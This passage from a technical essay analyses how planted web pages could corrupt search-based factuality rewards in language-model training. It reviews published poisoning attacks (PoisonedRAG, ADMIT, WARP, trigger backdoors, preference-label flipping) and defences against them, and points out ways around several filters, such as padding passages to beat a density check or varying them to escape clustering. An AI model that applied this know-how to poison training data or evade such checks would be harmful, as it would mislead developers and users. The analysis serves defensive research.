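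In the live-search run, planted pages could have affected the policy even before reinforcement learning began. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had the untrained model write ten answers to each of about 3,000 prompts and kept the one with the highest VeriScore precision as an example to imitate. If a planted page supported a false claim and so helped an answer get chosen, the policy would train directly on text containing that claim. A single wrong verdict would change which answer was kept only when the best answers had nearly equal scores.

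Both runs were research projects on models with at most eight billion parameters. The first author of the live-search paper works at Meta, but the paper doesn't describe how Meta trains the models in its products. Large laboratories publish much less about their commercial models, and measuring a finished model doesn't show how it was trained. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, for instance, defines a hallucination rate that Chen, Asai and colleagues adopted for their own tests, but a developer can report such a rate whatever reward it used in training. Outsiders therefore generally can't tell whether a commercial model was trained with a search-based factuality reward, let alone which pages its verifier read.

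### What an outside attacker doesn't know

An attacker targeting a particular training run has to guess what the policy will write about. Chen, Asai and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with OpenAI's models, and had GPT-4.1 select those that contained checkable facts. An attacker who knew that a developer planned to use WildChat could read its prompts and the models' replies, then prepare pages for many of the likely searches.

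Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had another language model write new prompts in the style of WildChat and of a factuality test, so nobody outside the team could have read them before training. The team has since published its data, but this would help an attacker only if a later project reused it. A commercial developer doesn't need to publish its prompts.

An attacker can partly avoid guessing by choosing pages that many different searches return. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) measures how widely a page appears with a score called recurrence. For related questions $Q = \{q_1, \dots, q_n\}$ and an agent $A$, the recurrence of a page $u$ is

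$$\rho_A(u;Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbb{1}[u \in R_A(q)],$$

where $R_A(q)$ is the set of pages the agent retrieves for question $q$. A score of 0.3 means that the page turns up for 30% of the questions. The paper's attack, WARP, adds false text to a page that already has high recurrence, for example by posting a comment on a popular Reddit thread. The attacker doesn't have to get a new page ranked or know any single question.

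Recurrence measures only whether the search returns the page. The system may still rank the page too low, cut off the comment or ignore it. VeriScore would be hard to poison this way because it reads only a snippet of each result, and Google might take the snippet from another part of the thread. A team that saves whole pages would keep the comment, and its keyword search could pick it out.

Timing is another problem for the attacker, because developers don't announce when they will collect pages for a saved set. Live search seems to give the attacker more time, but a training run can be short. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained on about 4,000 prompts with four answers each, and their verifier took less than five seconds per answer. Even checking the 16,000 answers one at a time would have taken only about 22 hours. Other parts of the training also take time, but an attacker who learned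 of the run on its first day would probably have been too late. With either design, the attacker would have to keep the pages online and highly ranked for months without knowing whether anyone was using them.

The attacker also can't submit claims to a verifier inside a training run or read its justifications. Access to justifications helped Fact2Fiction most when it could plant only a few passages. This obstacle is smaller when the verifier is built from public parts. Chen, Asai and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, an open model, and printed the verifier's full instructions in their paper. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues released the code for their fast version of VeriScore, which they ran on the open model Llama-3.3-70B. An attacker could run a copy of either verifier and test attacks on it, much as ADMIT does with a stand-in.

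An attacker with a copy of the verifier can test whether a passage persuades it, but not whether Google will return that passage when the training run searches. The attacker also gets no feedback until the developer releases the model. If the model then gives the false answer, it might be an ordinary hallucination.

### How often one fact comes up

Suppose that a run has 5,000 prompts, that the policy writes eight answers to each, and that every answer contains 20 claims. The verifier then returns

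$$5{,}000 \times 8 \times 20 = 800{,}000$$

verdicts in one pass through the prompts. A fact that only one prompt raises appears in at most eight answers. If each states it once, it accounts for one verdict in 100,000.

A planted page won't change all of these verdicts. If $n$ prompts raise the claim, and each prompt gets $G$ answers that each state the claim once, the expected number of changed verdicts is $nGrf$, where $r$ is the chance that the search returns the planted page and $f$ is the chance that the page then changes the verdict. With one planted passage among ten, ADMIT reversed about half of the verdicts, so $f = 0.5$ is a reasonable guess. Nobody has measured $r$ for a training run, so the value of 0.2 used here is an assumption.

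| Prompts that raise the claim | Verdicts on the claim | Share of all verdicts | Expected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.001% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 80 | 0.01% | 8 |
| 100 | 800 | 0.1% | 80 |

The eight answers to a single prompt probably state the claim in similar words, so they lead to similar searches and similar verdicts. Although the average is 0.8 changed verdicts per prompt, about nine times in ten none of the eight would change, and the rest of the time most or all of them would.

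Eight verdicts in 800,000 may have a disproportionate effect, because GRPO compares answers only with others in the same group. Changing all eight can reverse what the policy learns about the fact from that prompt. But Chen, Kulikov and colleagues went through their prompts once and made one update per group, so a fact raised by a single prompt could have influenced only one update in the run. The run produced about 640,000 verdicts, at roughly 40 claims per answer, and included at most four answers to any one prompt.

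Each prompt had more weight in the saved-page run. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained for about 2,000 steps, each with 16 prompts and eight answers per prompt, or about 256,000 answers in total. A prompt could appear in up to four passes, for up to 32 answers. The verifier judged each answer as a whole, so a planted page that contradicted the central fact of the question could have removed the reward from all 32. The policy would have learned from the planted page only if some answers in a group of eight had left out the fact or stated the falsehood.

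An attacker who wants a policy to learn one obscure claim therefore has a poor chance of success, even if the planted page works perfectly. The chances are better for a claim that many prompts raise, but more genuine pages tend to contradict the planted one.

### Poisoning a reward by accident

These difficulties apply to someone who sets out to attack a training run, but pages planted to influence chatbots can reach a verifier without anyone targeting training. The operators of the Pravda network, for example, don't need to know a developer's prompts or schedule. If their articles stay online, any factuality run that searches the web may retrieve some of them. Prompts based on real conversations also tend to cover the political subjects that propagandists care about.

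A broad narrative, such as the claim that the United States ran biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, could come up in answers about the war, arms control, public health or the careers of officials. Since VeriScore searches for each claim separately, a single narrative may lead to dozens of different searches. Some will concern details that only propaganda sites cover. If 2% of the 5,000 prompts in the example touched on the narrative, the bottom row of the table would apply without the attacker having to guess any prompts.

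The policy has to make a false claim occasionally before a reward can reinforce it, and it might learn that claim from the same pages that mislead the verifier. A model could pick up the claim from a network's articles during pretraining, when developers train it on text from the web, and then repeat it in some of its answers during reinforcement learning. The verifier could then find the same articles and mark the claim as supported. No experiment has tested this combined effect, but it could happen without anyone planning it.

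A falsehood that reaches the weights can also persist after the poisoned pages are gone. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), researchers continued training models on poisoned text. One model with three billion parameters kept naming Marseille as the capital of France even as it lost the ability to follow instructions and began to produce fragments that read like a travel forum. Other models invented plausible explanations for the false facts. Training on false text teaches a falsehood more directly than a reward does, so the experiment shows that false beliefs can persist but not that a reward would create them.

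A developer might not notice the problem from the records of a training run. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that even a complete record, including prompts, answers, verdicts, probabilities and gradients, can't expose the verifier's errors if the verifier is the only source of information about which answers are correct. Different sets of true answers are compatible with the same verdicts, and training would produce an identical record in each case. In the Nvidia example, a log showing that 1995 earned high rewards looks the same whether the company was founded in 1995 or the verifier read a false page.

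Accidental poisoning is therefore more plausible than a targeted attack, but the evidence suggests its effects would be uneven. A factuality reward would probably be most exposed in data voids, as the chatbots tested by Alyukov and colleagues were. Even there, training would favor a falsehood only if the pages led the verifier both to accept it and to mark the true answer as refuted, so propaganda is more likely to leave a model's existing errors uncorrected than to teach it new ones.

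### Other ways to corrupt a model

An attacker who wants a lasting effect on a model can also poison its pretraining text. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that a few hundred planted documents could give a language model a *backdoor*, a hidden response to a trigger phrase. The required number stayed roughly constant as the models and their training sets grew, so developers can't rely on the volume of genuine text to protect a larger model.

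That backdoor made the models produce gibberish, which is easier to teach than a false date. An invented trigger phrase has no established meaning to override, whereas many genuine pages give the correct date for Nvidia's founding. The document count therefore can't be applied to false facts. But poisoning pretraining data still requires less of someone who can only publish web pages, because the pages don't have to rank highly on Google or match the policy's claims. The developer only has to collect them, and they have to pass its filters.

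Attackers can also poison preference data, which are pairs of answers labelled better and worse. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They poisoned up to three kinds of training data: example answers, the preference pairs for *direct preference optimization* (DPO), and the pairs used to train a reward model. DPO trains a policy directly on preference pairs. A reward model is a separate model that learns from such pairs to score answers, and PPO then trains the policy on those scores.

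Flipping the labels on 2% of the DPO pairs made a small Qwen model comply with every triggered request, and flipping 1.5% made it comply with 92.8% of them. Flipping 5% of the reward model's pairs had almost no effect on its own. Poisoned example answers created a backdoor at first, but clean preference training suppressed it. Combining attacks required much less poison. Poisoning 0.5% of the 4,500 examples that teach refusal (about 22) and 1% of the DPO pairs again made the Qwen model comply every time.

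Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, show why the cost can rise with the size of the dataset. For a simplified kind of model trained with DPO, they prove that an attacker who wants to produce a chosen policy exactly must flip at least

$$|\mathcal{F}| \ge \frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert_2}{2\beta}$$

labels. Here $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the clean training loss at the policy the attacker wants, and $\beta$ is a DPO setting. The length of the gradient, $\lVert g^\dagger \rVert_2$, measures how strongly the clean data pull the model away from that policy, and each flipped label can cancel at most $2\beta$ of the pull. The loss adds up all the comparisons, so the pull usually grows with the dataset. It is smaller if the attacker's policy differs little from the clean one. Changing a single obscure fact might therefore take few flips, provided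 that suitable pairs exist. Yang and colleagues also cite a proof that an attacker who adds new pairs instead of flipping existing ones needs a number proportional to the original dataset.

These attacks need write access to the developer's data, or a way to slip bad labels into it. The table compares them with the attacks that rely on published pages:

| Target | What the attacker must influence | Amount tested | Result |
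|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a factuality reward | Search results or saved pages | None | Unknown |
| Pretraining text | Documents the developer collects | A few hundred | Gibberish after a trigger phrase |
| Preference pairs for DPO | Labels in the dataset | 2% of pairs | Compliance with all triggered requests |
| Preference pairs for a reward model | Labels in the dataset | 5% of pairs | Almost none on its own |
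| Example answers | Entries in the dataset | Up to 4% of refusal examples | None after clean DPO |

Sanderson and colleagues leave GRPO out of their experiments because, they argue, it has "no injection surface" for poisoned preferences. This is reasonable for mathematics, where a program compares the answer with a known result and uses no outside text. But a factuality reward that relies on search uses text that anyone might have written, so whether outsiders can poison GRPO training depends on how the reward is computed.

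GRPO is also vulnerable when developers share training with people they don't trust. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied decentralized training, in which different participants contribute answers. An attacker writes a correct answer and inserts malicious text where the reward doesn't check for it. Since GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, the policy learns the inserted text along with the correct solution. This attack needs no false evidence, but the attacker must take part in the training run.

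An attacker who can alter preference labels therefore already has a tested method with known requirements. Someone who can only publish pages would do better to target pretraining data. Poisoning the evidence that a verifier uses to assign rewards makes most sense as a side effect of publishing pages for another purpose.

### Which attackers are plausible

Propagandists and commercial spammers are the most plausible source of poisoned rewards. They already publish pages to influence chatbots and search results, and the same pages can influence a verifier used in training at no extra cost. They have little control over which verdicts change, but they don't need it because they benefit whenever a model repeats their claims.

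The next group is people who edit or comment on widely read pages. A company that wants praise for its products could add text to forum threads that appear in many searches, as in the WARP attack. Its target would be ordinary users of AI search tools, but a developer collecting evidence for a verifier might save the threads too. A small company's products probably come up in few training prompts, so the effect on a policy would usually be slight.

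A supplier of one of the verifier's components, such as its retriever, is a less likely attacker but could do more damage. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), researchers trained a retriever to return a chosen document, an article about Pavia Cathedral, whenever a trigger appeared in the query. They tested it with a search agent on 1,000 questions from each dataset. With the trigger present, every round of searching returned the article for at least 99.8% of questions, and the F1 score of the agent's answers fell by 22.5 to 30.1 points. Without the trigger, the article appeared for only 1.8% to 2.7% of questions, so an ordinary test might miss the backdoor.

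Neither of the two factuality runs used a downloaded retriever of this kind. Chen, Asai and colleagues searched their saved pages with BM25, which has no trained weights that could hide a backdoor, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used Google. Someone who publishes a collection of saved evidence could cause similar trouble by including false pages, which would then reach every team that reused the collection.

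An outsider who targets one fact in one particular run is the least plausible of these attackers. They would have to predict the prompt, get a page ranked in time, make the verifier refute the truth as well as support the falsehood, and hope that a handful of answers changed the policy. A state agency would have the resources to try this for thousands of claims at once, but its campaign would then look much like existing propaganda networks. An employee with access to the training code could do far more than any outsider, but would have no reason to plant pages because they could change the rewards directly.

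## Can a verifier detect or outvote planted documents?

A developer can't stop strangers from publishing false pages, but can check search results before the verifier relies on them. The check might discard passages that look planted, limit how much any one passage counts, or weigh passages by source. Researchers have tested such defences mostly on question-answering systems attacked with PoisonedRAG, whose planted passages open with a copy of the question. The copied question makes these passages unusually easy to spot, and defences that stop PoisonedRAG often do much worse against later attacks.

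### Does planted text read differently?

An obvious idea is to reject text that a language model finds improbable. *Perplexity* measures this. For a passage of $n$ words,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each word after reading the ones before it. The half-random words that HotFlip puts at the front of a white-box PoisonedRAG passage should have a high perplexity. But language models write most planted passages, and they write by choosing probable words.

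Wu and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on ADMIT's passages, mixing one planted passage with nine genuine ones for each claim. The filter's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random planted passage as more suspicious than a random genuine one, was 0.23, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It flagged over 60% of the genuine passages and missed more than 80% of the planted ones. A developer could reverse the filter to reject unusually smooth text, which would raise the AUC to 0.77. But this would discard a lot of well-written evidence, and an attacker could get around it by adding a few clumsy phrases.

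He and colleagues also found that the perplexities of Fact2Fiction's passages overlapped heavily with those of genuine passages. Both teams say they used cl100k_base, but this is a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces and assigns no probabilities, so it isn't clear what either team computed. I wouldn't rely on the exact figures, though the general result is what one would expect.

Wu and colleagues then tried FakeWatch, a fake-news detector trained on news articles. They gave it 500 of ADMIT's passages and 500 genuine ones from each dataset, and it labelled nearly all the planted passages as real. A filter that flags passages that share unusually few words with the rest of the results also failed, because planted passages overlapped with one another at least as much as genuine ones did.

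A detector trained on one attacker's output may also miss another's. When Wu and colleagues had several models argue that KFC has no store in Kentucky, one wrote a flat denial, another invented a state regulation, and a third described a press conference. Developers also can't count on language models refusing to write such text. Of nine models tested as writers, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused, and it did so for 6.5% to 23.0% of claims, depending on the dataset.

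### Rewording the claim and clustering the results

Many planted passages copy the expected query, so a verifier could reword each claim before searching. He et al. tested this by preparing attacks for one wording of a claim and giving the fact-checker another.

They also tested a filter from TrustRAG (Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which compares the retrieved passages with one another. An algorithm called K-means sorts them into two groups by the similarity of their embeddings, and the filter treats a tightly packed group as suspect. PoisonedRAG's passages for a claim all open with the same sentence and make the same point, so they lie close together. The table gives the results at a 1% poison rate, in % of claims:

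| Checker and attack | Reversed, no defence | Reversed, claim reworded | Reversed, clustering | Any wrong verdict, no defence | Any wrong verdict, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME, PoisonedRAG | 33.5 | 34.2 | 10.0 | 47.6 | 35.3 |
| DEFAME, Fact2Fiction | 42.4 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 55.8 | 47.2 |
| InFact, PoisonedRAG | 35.8 | 35.4 | 13.9 | 53.6 | 29.6 |
| InFact, Fact2Fiction | 46.0 | 39.4 | 26.6 | 65.3 | 47.5 |

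Rewording made no real difference to PoisonedRAG's success here, probably because DEFAME and InFact already write their own queries. Rewording lowered Fact2Fiction's success by three to seven points.

Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on ReAct agents, which reformulate their queries as they search. The ADMIT attack succeeded between 37% and 65% of the time with the fewest planted passages and between 88% and 94% with the most. Wu and colleagues suggest that when the evidence conflicts, these agents tend to settle on a confident answer instead of withholding judgement.

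Clustering worked much better. It cut the planted share of DEFAME's evidence from 65.6% to 13.4% under PoisonedRAG, but only from 64.8% to 46.2% under Fact2Fiction. Fact2Fiction writes passages for different questions to match the checker's searches, so the passages are less alike. It wasn't designed to avoid the filter, and an attacker who knew about the filter could vary the passages further. An attacker who plants only one passage doesn't need to vary anything, because one passage can't form a cluster.

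DEFAME also improved less than the drop in reversals suggests. Under PoisonedRAG, reversals fell by 23.5 points, but wrong verdicts of all kinds fell by only 12.3, because the share of claims that DEFAME moved to "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence" rose from 14.1% to 25.3%.

He and colleagues don't report how the filter affects accuracy when nobody is attacking. It could lower accuracy, because genuine pages about a well-known fact can be nearly identical. If eight pages give Nvidia's founding year in almost the same words, a filter that treats close agreement as a sign of an attack might throw out the best evidence.

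### Filters built around one attack

Zou and colleagues considered rewording, perplexity checks and duplicate removal as defenses when they introduced PoisonedRAG. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, judge these measures too weak and propose FilterRAG, which looks for passages that contain many words from the question and its answer.

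FilterRAG first has a small language model answer the question $q$ from one retrieved passage $d$ alone. Calling that answer $a$, it computes

$$\text{density}(d) = \frac{\sum_{w \in (q \oplus a) \cap d} \text{freq}(w, d)}{\text{number of different words in } d}.$$

The sum counts how often words from the question or answer, or words with similar meanings, occur in the passage. The filter discards any passage with a density of 0.2 or more. If matching words occur 12 times in a planted passage with 40 different words, its density is 0.3 and the filter removes it, but a genuine passage with 12 matches and 80 different words has a density of 0.15 and stays.

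A second version, ML-FilterRAG, combines density with perplexity and two other measures in a small classifier trained on PoisonedRAG passages. With GPT-4 answering, the two versions cut the black-box attack's success rate from 82–90% to 3–9%, and accuracy came within four points of its level without an attack. With LLaMA-3, accuracy stayed 3 to 16 points below that level. Edemacu and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls short by at most 0.2%, but that is the smallest gap in their results.

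The threshold has to be set carefully. On MS-MARCO, lowering it to 0.1 cut the attack's success rate from 9% to 5% but also cut accuracy from 84.0% to 62.4%. Raising it to 0.3 increased the attack's success rate to 20% and reduced accuracy to 76.4%.

The test conditions also favored the filter, because each question came with exactly two planted and two genuine passages, and the system needed to keep two. In PoisonedRAG's tests, nearly all the retrieved passages were planted, so a perfect filter would often have left the model with no passages.

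An attacker who knew the formula could add unrelated words to lower the planted passage's density. In the example, 25 such words would lower it to 12/65, or about 0.18, though they might also lower the passage's rank. In fact-checking, a density filter could also easily mistake an honest source for a planted passage, because the query is itself a statement. A search snippet that plainly confirms when, where and by whom Nvidia was founded consists mostly of words from the claim.

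### Reading the model instead of the text

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) classifies answers as poisoned or correct using the language model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes the input. It records the activations at the last token of the input, after the model has processed the question and all the passages. A small neural network then turns them into a point in space. The network is trained to place points for poisoned answers near one another and far from points for correct answers. A new answer gets the label of the nearest of about 100 labelled examples.

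Across five models and three question sets, RevPRAG caught between 97.0% and 99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 7.0% of correct ones. It did about as well when only one of the five retrieved passages was planted. The extra check takes about two milliseconds.

The activations may contribute less to RevPRAG's results than they first appear to. Tan and colleagues also tested a detector that reads only the retrieved text. On HotpotQA, it caught 95.6% of poisoned answers with 1.8% false alarms, compared with 97.3% and 1.7% for RevPRAG. The planted passages in these tests were evidently recognizable from their wording, whereas ADMIT's were not when Wu and colleagues tried a fake-news detector. RevPRAG was also trained on clear-cut examples, either correct answers drawn from accurate passages or the attacker's answers drawn from planted ones, so it didn't learn from cases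 in which a model wasn't misled by a planted passage or repeated an honest mistake.

Even a detector this accurate would raise mostly false alarms when poisoning is rare. Suppose that 80 of a verifier's 800,000 verdicts are poisoned, as in the earlier estimate for a claim raised by 100 prompts. A detector that catches 98% of poisoned verdicts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would find 78 of the 80 and raise about 8,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in a hundred would be right.

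RevPRAG needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with models available only through a company's interface. It also flags an answer without correcting it. Tan and colleagues tested it on three ways of writing planted text, but not against an attacker trying to avoid detection.

### Several filters in a row

A planted passage has to rank highly, contain the falsehood and persuade the model. In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) argue that an attacker will struggle to do all this while also passing three unrelated checks.

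The first check sorts the retrieved passages into three clusters, using a different embedding model from the retriever's, and keeps the largest. This is nearly the reverse of TrustRAG's approach, and it relies on planted passages being a minority. The second check compares the query with the first 20 tokens of each passage and discards the passage if the two overlap too closely. The third has a language model answer the question from memory, then discards passages that clearly contradict that answer, unless they give evidence that the facts have really changed. By default, the third check runs only when the first two disagree.

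The team tested the system with 50 retrieved passages, five planted ones per question and GPT-3.5 answering. Both measures are in %:

| Defence | Natural Questions: accuracy / attack success | HotpotQA: accuracy / attack success | MS-MARCO: accuracy / attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76 / – | 74 / – | 82 / – |
| Attack, no defence | 33 / 67 | 13 / 87 | 32 / 64 |
| TrustRAG | 74 / 2 | 57 / 11 | 60 / 20 |
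| TRIS | 74 / 3 | 58 / 14 | 76 / 4 |

Most of this success comes from the simplest part, which compares the query with the start of each passage. On Natural Questions, that comparison alone reduced the attack's success rate from 67% to 4%. The memory check alone left it at 68%.

Bin Munir and colleagues then had the attacker reword the question at the front of each passage. This barely affected retrieval, with an average of 4.97 of the five passages still reaching the top 50. The overlap check then removed only one passage in every hundred queries, and the attack's success against the first two checks rose to 32% on Natural Questions and 44% on HotpotQA. Running the memory check on every query lowered the success rate on Natural Questions to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per query. ADMIT's passages, which don't repeat the claim verbatim, would probably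 get past the overlap check too.

Clustering separates planted passages from genuine ones poorly. With reworded passages, it removed about 17 of the 50 results per query on Natural Questions, of which only 2.5 were planted. That was about half of the planted passages and a third of the genuine ones. Bin Munir and colleagues also report that using a separate embedding model made no measurable difference, although this was part of their reason for the design.

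TRIS failed when the system retrieved only five passages, and the attack succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. The team attributes this to unreliable clustering in such a small set. A simpler explanation is that the five planted passages filled all five places. TRIS passes on the unfiltered results if its checks would remove everything, so the model would have read only planted text. DEFAME and InFact retrieve five passages per search and VeriScore at most ten, so the results for 50 passages are a poor guide to how well TRIS would protect them.

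The memory check has a drawback that matters more for a verifier than for a chatbot. Developers give verifiers outside evidence because models have learned some facts wrongly. If a model has learned that Nvidia was founded in 1995, the check could discard the pages that would correct it. On ten questions about events after the model's training data ended, the check abstained every time and removed no genuine passages. This suggests that it handles facts the model has never seen safely, but those questions don't test facts the model has learned wrongly. The exception for real changes could also let through attacks such as CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG, which claim that the true answer is out of date. Bin Munir and colleagues tested only variants of PoisonedRAG.

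### Giving each document one vote

A verifier can limit the harm that any one document does without deciding which documents are false. RobustRAG (Xiang and colleagues, 2024) does this by having the language model read each retrieved document separately and combining the results. For free-text answers, it combines keywords that appear in enough of the responses. A verifier has only a few verdicts to choose from, so it can count votes.

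Suppose a search for the claim that Nvidia was founded in 1993 returns five genuine pages. Four support the claim and one doesn't mention the year. An attacker gets one false page into the top five, pushing out one of the supporting pages. The vote is now three to one with one abstention, and the verdict is still "supported". The planted page counts for only one vote whatever it contains, even an instruction to ignore the other documents, because the model reads each page separately.

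This reasoning gives a guarantee, or *certificate*, that doesn't depend on how clever the planted text is. Let $n_1$ be the number of votes for the leading verdict without an attack and $n_2$ the number for the runner-up. Each planted document can remove at most one vote from the leader and add one to the runner-up. The verdict therefore can't change if

$$n_1 - m > n_2 + m, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad n_1 - n_2 > 2m,$$

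where $m$ is the number of planted documents among those retrieved. With four votes to none, the guarantee covers one planted page. Two could produce a tie at two votes each, and three would win by three to one.

The guarantee is weaker when few genuine pages address the claim. If only two of the five support it and the rest don't address it, one planted page can force a tie. Zhang, Chen and colleagues checked what a retriever returns and found that such sparse coverage is common. The certificate therefore mainly protects well-documented claims, which are also the hardest to poison. It also guarantees only that the attack won't change the verdict, so a verdict that was already wrong stays wrong.

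Once most of the retrieved documents are planted, no way of counting them can make a verifier reliable. Suppose three retrieved pages give the year as 1995 and two give it as 1993. The three could be genuine or planted, with identical texts in both cases. A rule that uses only the texts must return the same verdict in both cases, so it must be wrong in one. The verifier needs other information to tell them apart, such as what the model learned in training or who published each page. PoisonedRAG and ADMIT often fill nearly all of the top five places, so no guarantee based only on the texts can cover these attacks.

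Reading documents separately can reduce accuracy even when it blocks most attacks. Bin Munir and colleagues tested a simplified version of RobustRAG with five planted passages among 50. The defense held the attack's success rate to between 1% and 5%, but accuracy on HotpotQA fell to 5%, compared with 74% for an undefended system not under attack. No single passage contains the full answer to a typical HotpotQA question.

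In a smaller test with a lower threshold for keeping keywords, RobustRAG reached 66.7% accuracy on HotpotQA with 3.3% attack success, beating TRIS on both measures. But that test had only 30 questions, and the original setting scored 53.3% accuracy in it, compared with 5% before. The team couldn't explain the difference, so neither figure for HotpotQA deserves much trust. The amount of computing is clearer, at 31 to 36 model calls per query.

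Voting can also fail when a claim has several parts. If a claim says who founded Nvidia, when and where, one page may name the founder, another the year and a third the place. Under VeriScore's rule, no single page supports the whole claim, so a vote would return "not enough evidence" even though the pages together settle it. A verifier could vote on each part separately, but this would require more calls and create more chances for error.

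### When voting helps the attacker

Wu and colleagues tested voting against ADMIT with results that look alarming at first. The undefended figures match those for GPT-4o with five planted passages among ten. The table gives ADMIT's success rate in %:

| Dataset | No defence | One vote per passage | One vote per group | Most confident group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 63 | 93 | 54 | 33 |
| HealthVer | 59 | 78 | 43 | 47 |
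| SciFact | 82 | 98 | 52 | 62 |
| Climate-FEVER | 67 | 87 | 48 | 43 |

With one vote per passage, ADMIT's average success rate rose from 68% to 89%. This is because all five planted passages count as votes for the false verdict, while several of the five genuine ones probably contain too little about the claim to count for either verdict. Planted passages can win even as a minority of the documents, as long as they outnumber the genuine passages that count as votes.

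Reading documents separately before voting also helps the attacker, because ADMIT's passages are designed to overcome contrary evidence, and the verifier doesn't see that evidence when it reads a planted passage alone. Voting should work better against a CorruptRAG passage that dismisses the other documents, at least if only one is planted.

Wu and colleagues chose the least favourable conditions for voting. A single planted passage among ten would be outvoted whenever at least two genuine passages supported the opposite position. The paper doesn't report how voting performs in that case.

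Grouping the passages before the vote was more effective. The verifier sorts them into three groups and gives each group one vote, so five near-copies count only once. In the last method, the model writes a passage from memory, groups it with the retrieved ones, and accepts the verdict of the group it is most confident in. This method did best on FEVER, whose general-knowledge claims a model is likely to remember, but did worse than group voting on the scientific and medical claims.

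Neither method brought ADMIT's success rate below a third, even though the attacker did not try to exploit them. Under group voting, two of the three groups decide the verdict, so an obvious strategy would be to write some passages in the style of a news report and others in the style of a scientific summary, hoping they land in different groups.

### Who published it?

In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) argues that defences against prompt injection are limited because they look for hidden commands, while an attacker can mislead an AI agent just as well with false or slanted information. He therefore argues that an agent, like a careful human reader, should look for independent evidence and ask whether the source deserves trust. Automated fact-checking already attempts this, and he proposes that agents use it for "cognitive self-defense".

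The proposal fits the limit on voting described above, since a verifier can use outside information, such as a page's publisher, to distinguish two otherwise identical sets of texts. Based on their own tests, Wu and colleagues similarly call for defences that track where information comes from.

But a fact-checker can't protect an agent from false pages if the same pages mislead the fact-checker. ADMIT and Fact2Fiction were built to mislead fact-checkers in this way. A fact-checker that searches the same web to check a planted page may also find more pages from the same attacker. Schlichtkrull's argument therefore applies to fact-checkers as much as to the agents they might defend. A verifier that treats every retrieved passage as equally reliable does only half of what he recommends.

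A verifier could put source quality into numbers by estimating how often each source is right. Let $r_i$ be that share for source $i$, and let $s_i$ be +1 if the source supports the claim and −1 if it contradicts it. If the sources make mistakes independently, the evidence combines as

$$\log\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} = \log\frac{P_0(\text{true})}{P_0(\text{false})} + \sum_i s_i \log\frac{r_i}{1-r_i},$$

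where $P_0$ is the probability before reading anything. A source that is right 95% of the time adds or subtracts 2.94. An unknown site that is right 60% of the time counts for only 0.41.

Suppose one trusted page gives Nvidia's founding year as 1993, several unknown pages give 1995, and the verifier starts from even odds. The trusted page outweighs seven unknown pages but not eight. Weighting pages by trust makes the attacker publish more pages than an equal vote would require, but the attacker can still produce the false verdict.

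Rating the sources is difficult because there are so many. According to He and colleagues, the saved pages in AVeriTeC come from 397,491 sources, including sites where anyone can post. A company like NewsGuard can rate major news sites but not hundreds of thousands of small ones. A developer could instead estimate reliability from how often a site's claims match settled facts, but an attacker could then earn a good rating by publishing accurate pages for a while before adding a false one.

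Low ratings for unknown sites would have protected a chatbot from Germain's page about hot dogs. But true claims about a small firm or a minor official may appear only on sites that nobody has rated. A verifier that requires a trusted source will return "not enough evidence" for these claims, and a policy trained on a VeriScore reward would learn to leave them out.

### Edited pages, impostors and copies

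A site's reputation helps an attacker who can write on the site. A Wikipedia edit or a comment in a popular forum thread gets the site's reputation, and a page on an expired domain that the attacker has bought can get the domain's. In the example above, suppose the attacker alters the one trusted page to give 1995, while three unknown sites correctly give 1993. The formula then gives 1993 a probability of only 15%. With equal weights, the three correct pages would have outvoted the altered one.

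A rating should therefore apply to whoever wrote the text, who may not be the site's owner. A verifier could treat a forum's comments as coming from unknown sources, or prefer versions of a Wikipedia article that have survived for some time. Preferring those versions would filter out most vandalism, but not a small false detail that no editor has noticed.

Impersonation is even easier when the verifier reads only the text of a passage, because the text can name any publisher. ADMIT's passages included invented statements from health authorities, with web addresses. The AuthChain experiments showed that claims of authority also influence language models, so asking a model to judge credibility from the text could make it easier to fool. The search system should supply the real address separately, and the verifier should ignore any claims in the passage about its origin.

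Even a real address needs careful reading, because an impostor can register one that looks official. Chatbots that see the address don't reliably use it, and the ones Alyukov and colleagues tested almost never warned readers about Pravda.

Copies undermine corroboration, the other half of Schlichtkrull's advice. The formula assumes that sources err independently, but the Pravda network's sites repeat the same material. If the eight unknown pages that give 1995 all belong to one network, they should count as one source, which raises the probability of 1993 from 43% to 93%.

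The verifier can make that correction only if it can identify which pages share an origin. Comparing their wording finds exact copies, but a language model can easily rewrite a story eight times. In ADMIT's tests, planted passages shared about as many words with one another as genuine ones did, so no threshold for word overlap would have separated the two. Ten newspapers may also print the same news agency report, and a verifier that counts them as ten confirmations would be wrong if the agency made a mistake.

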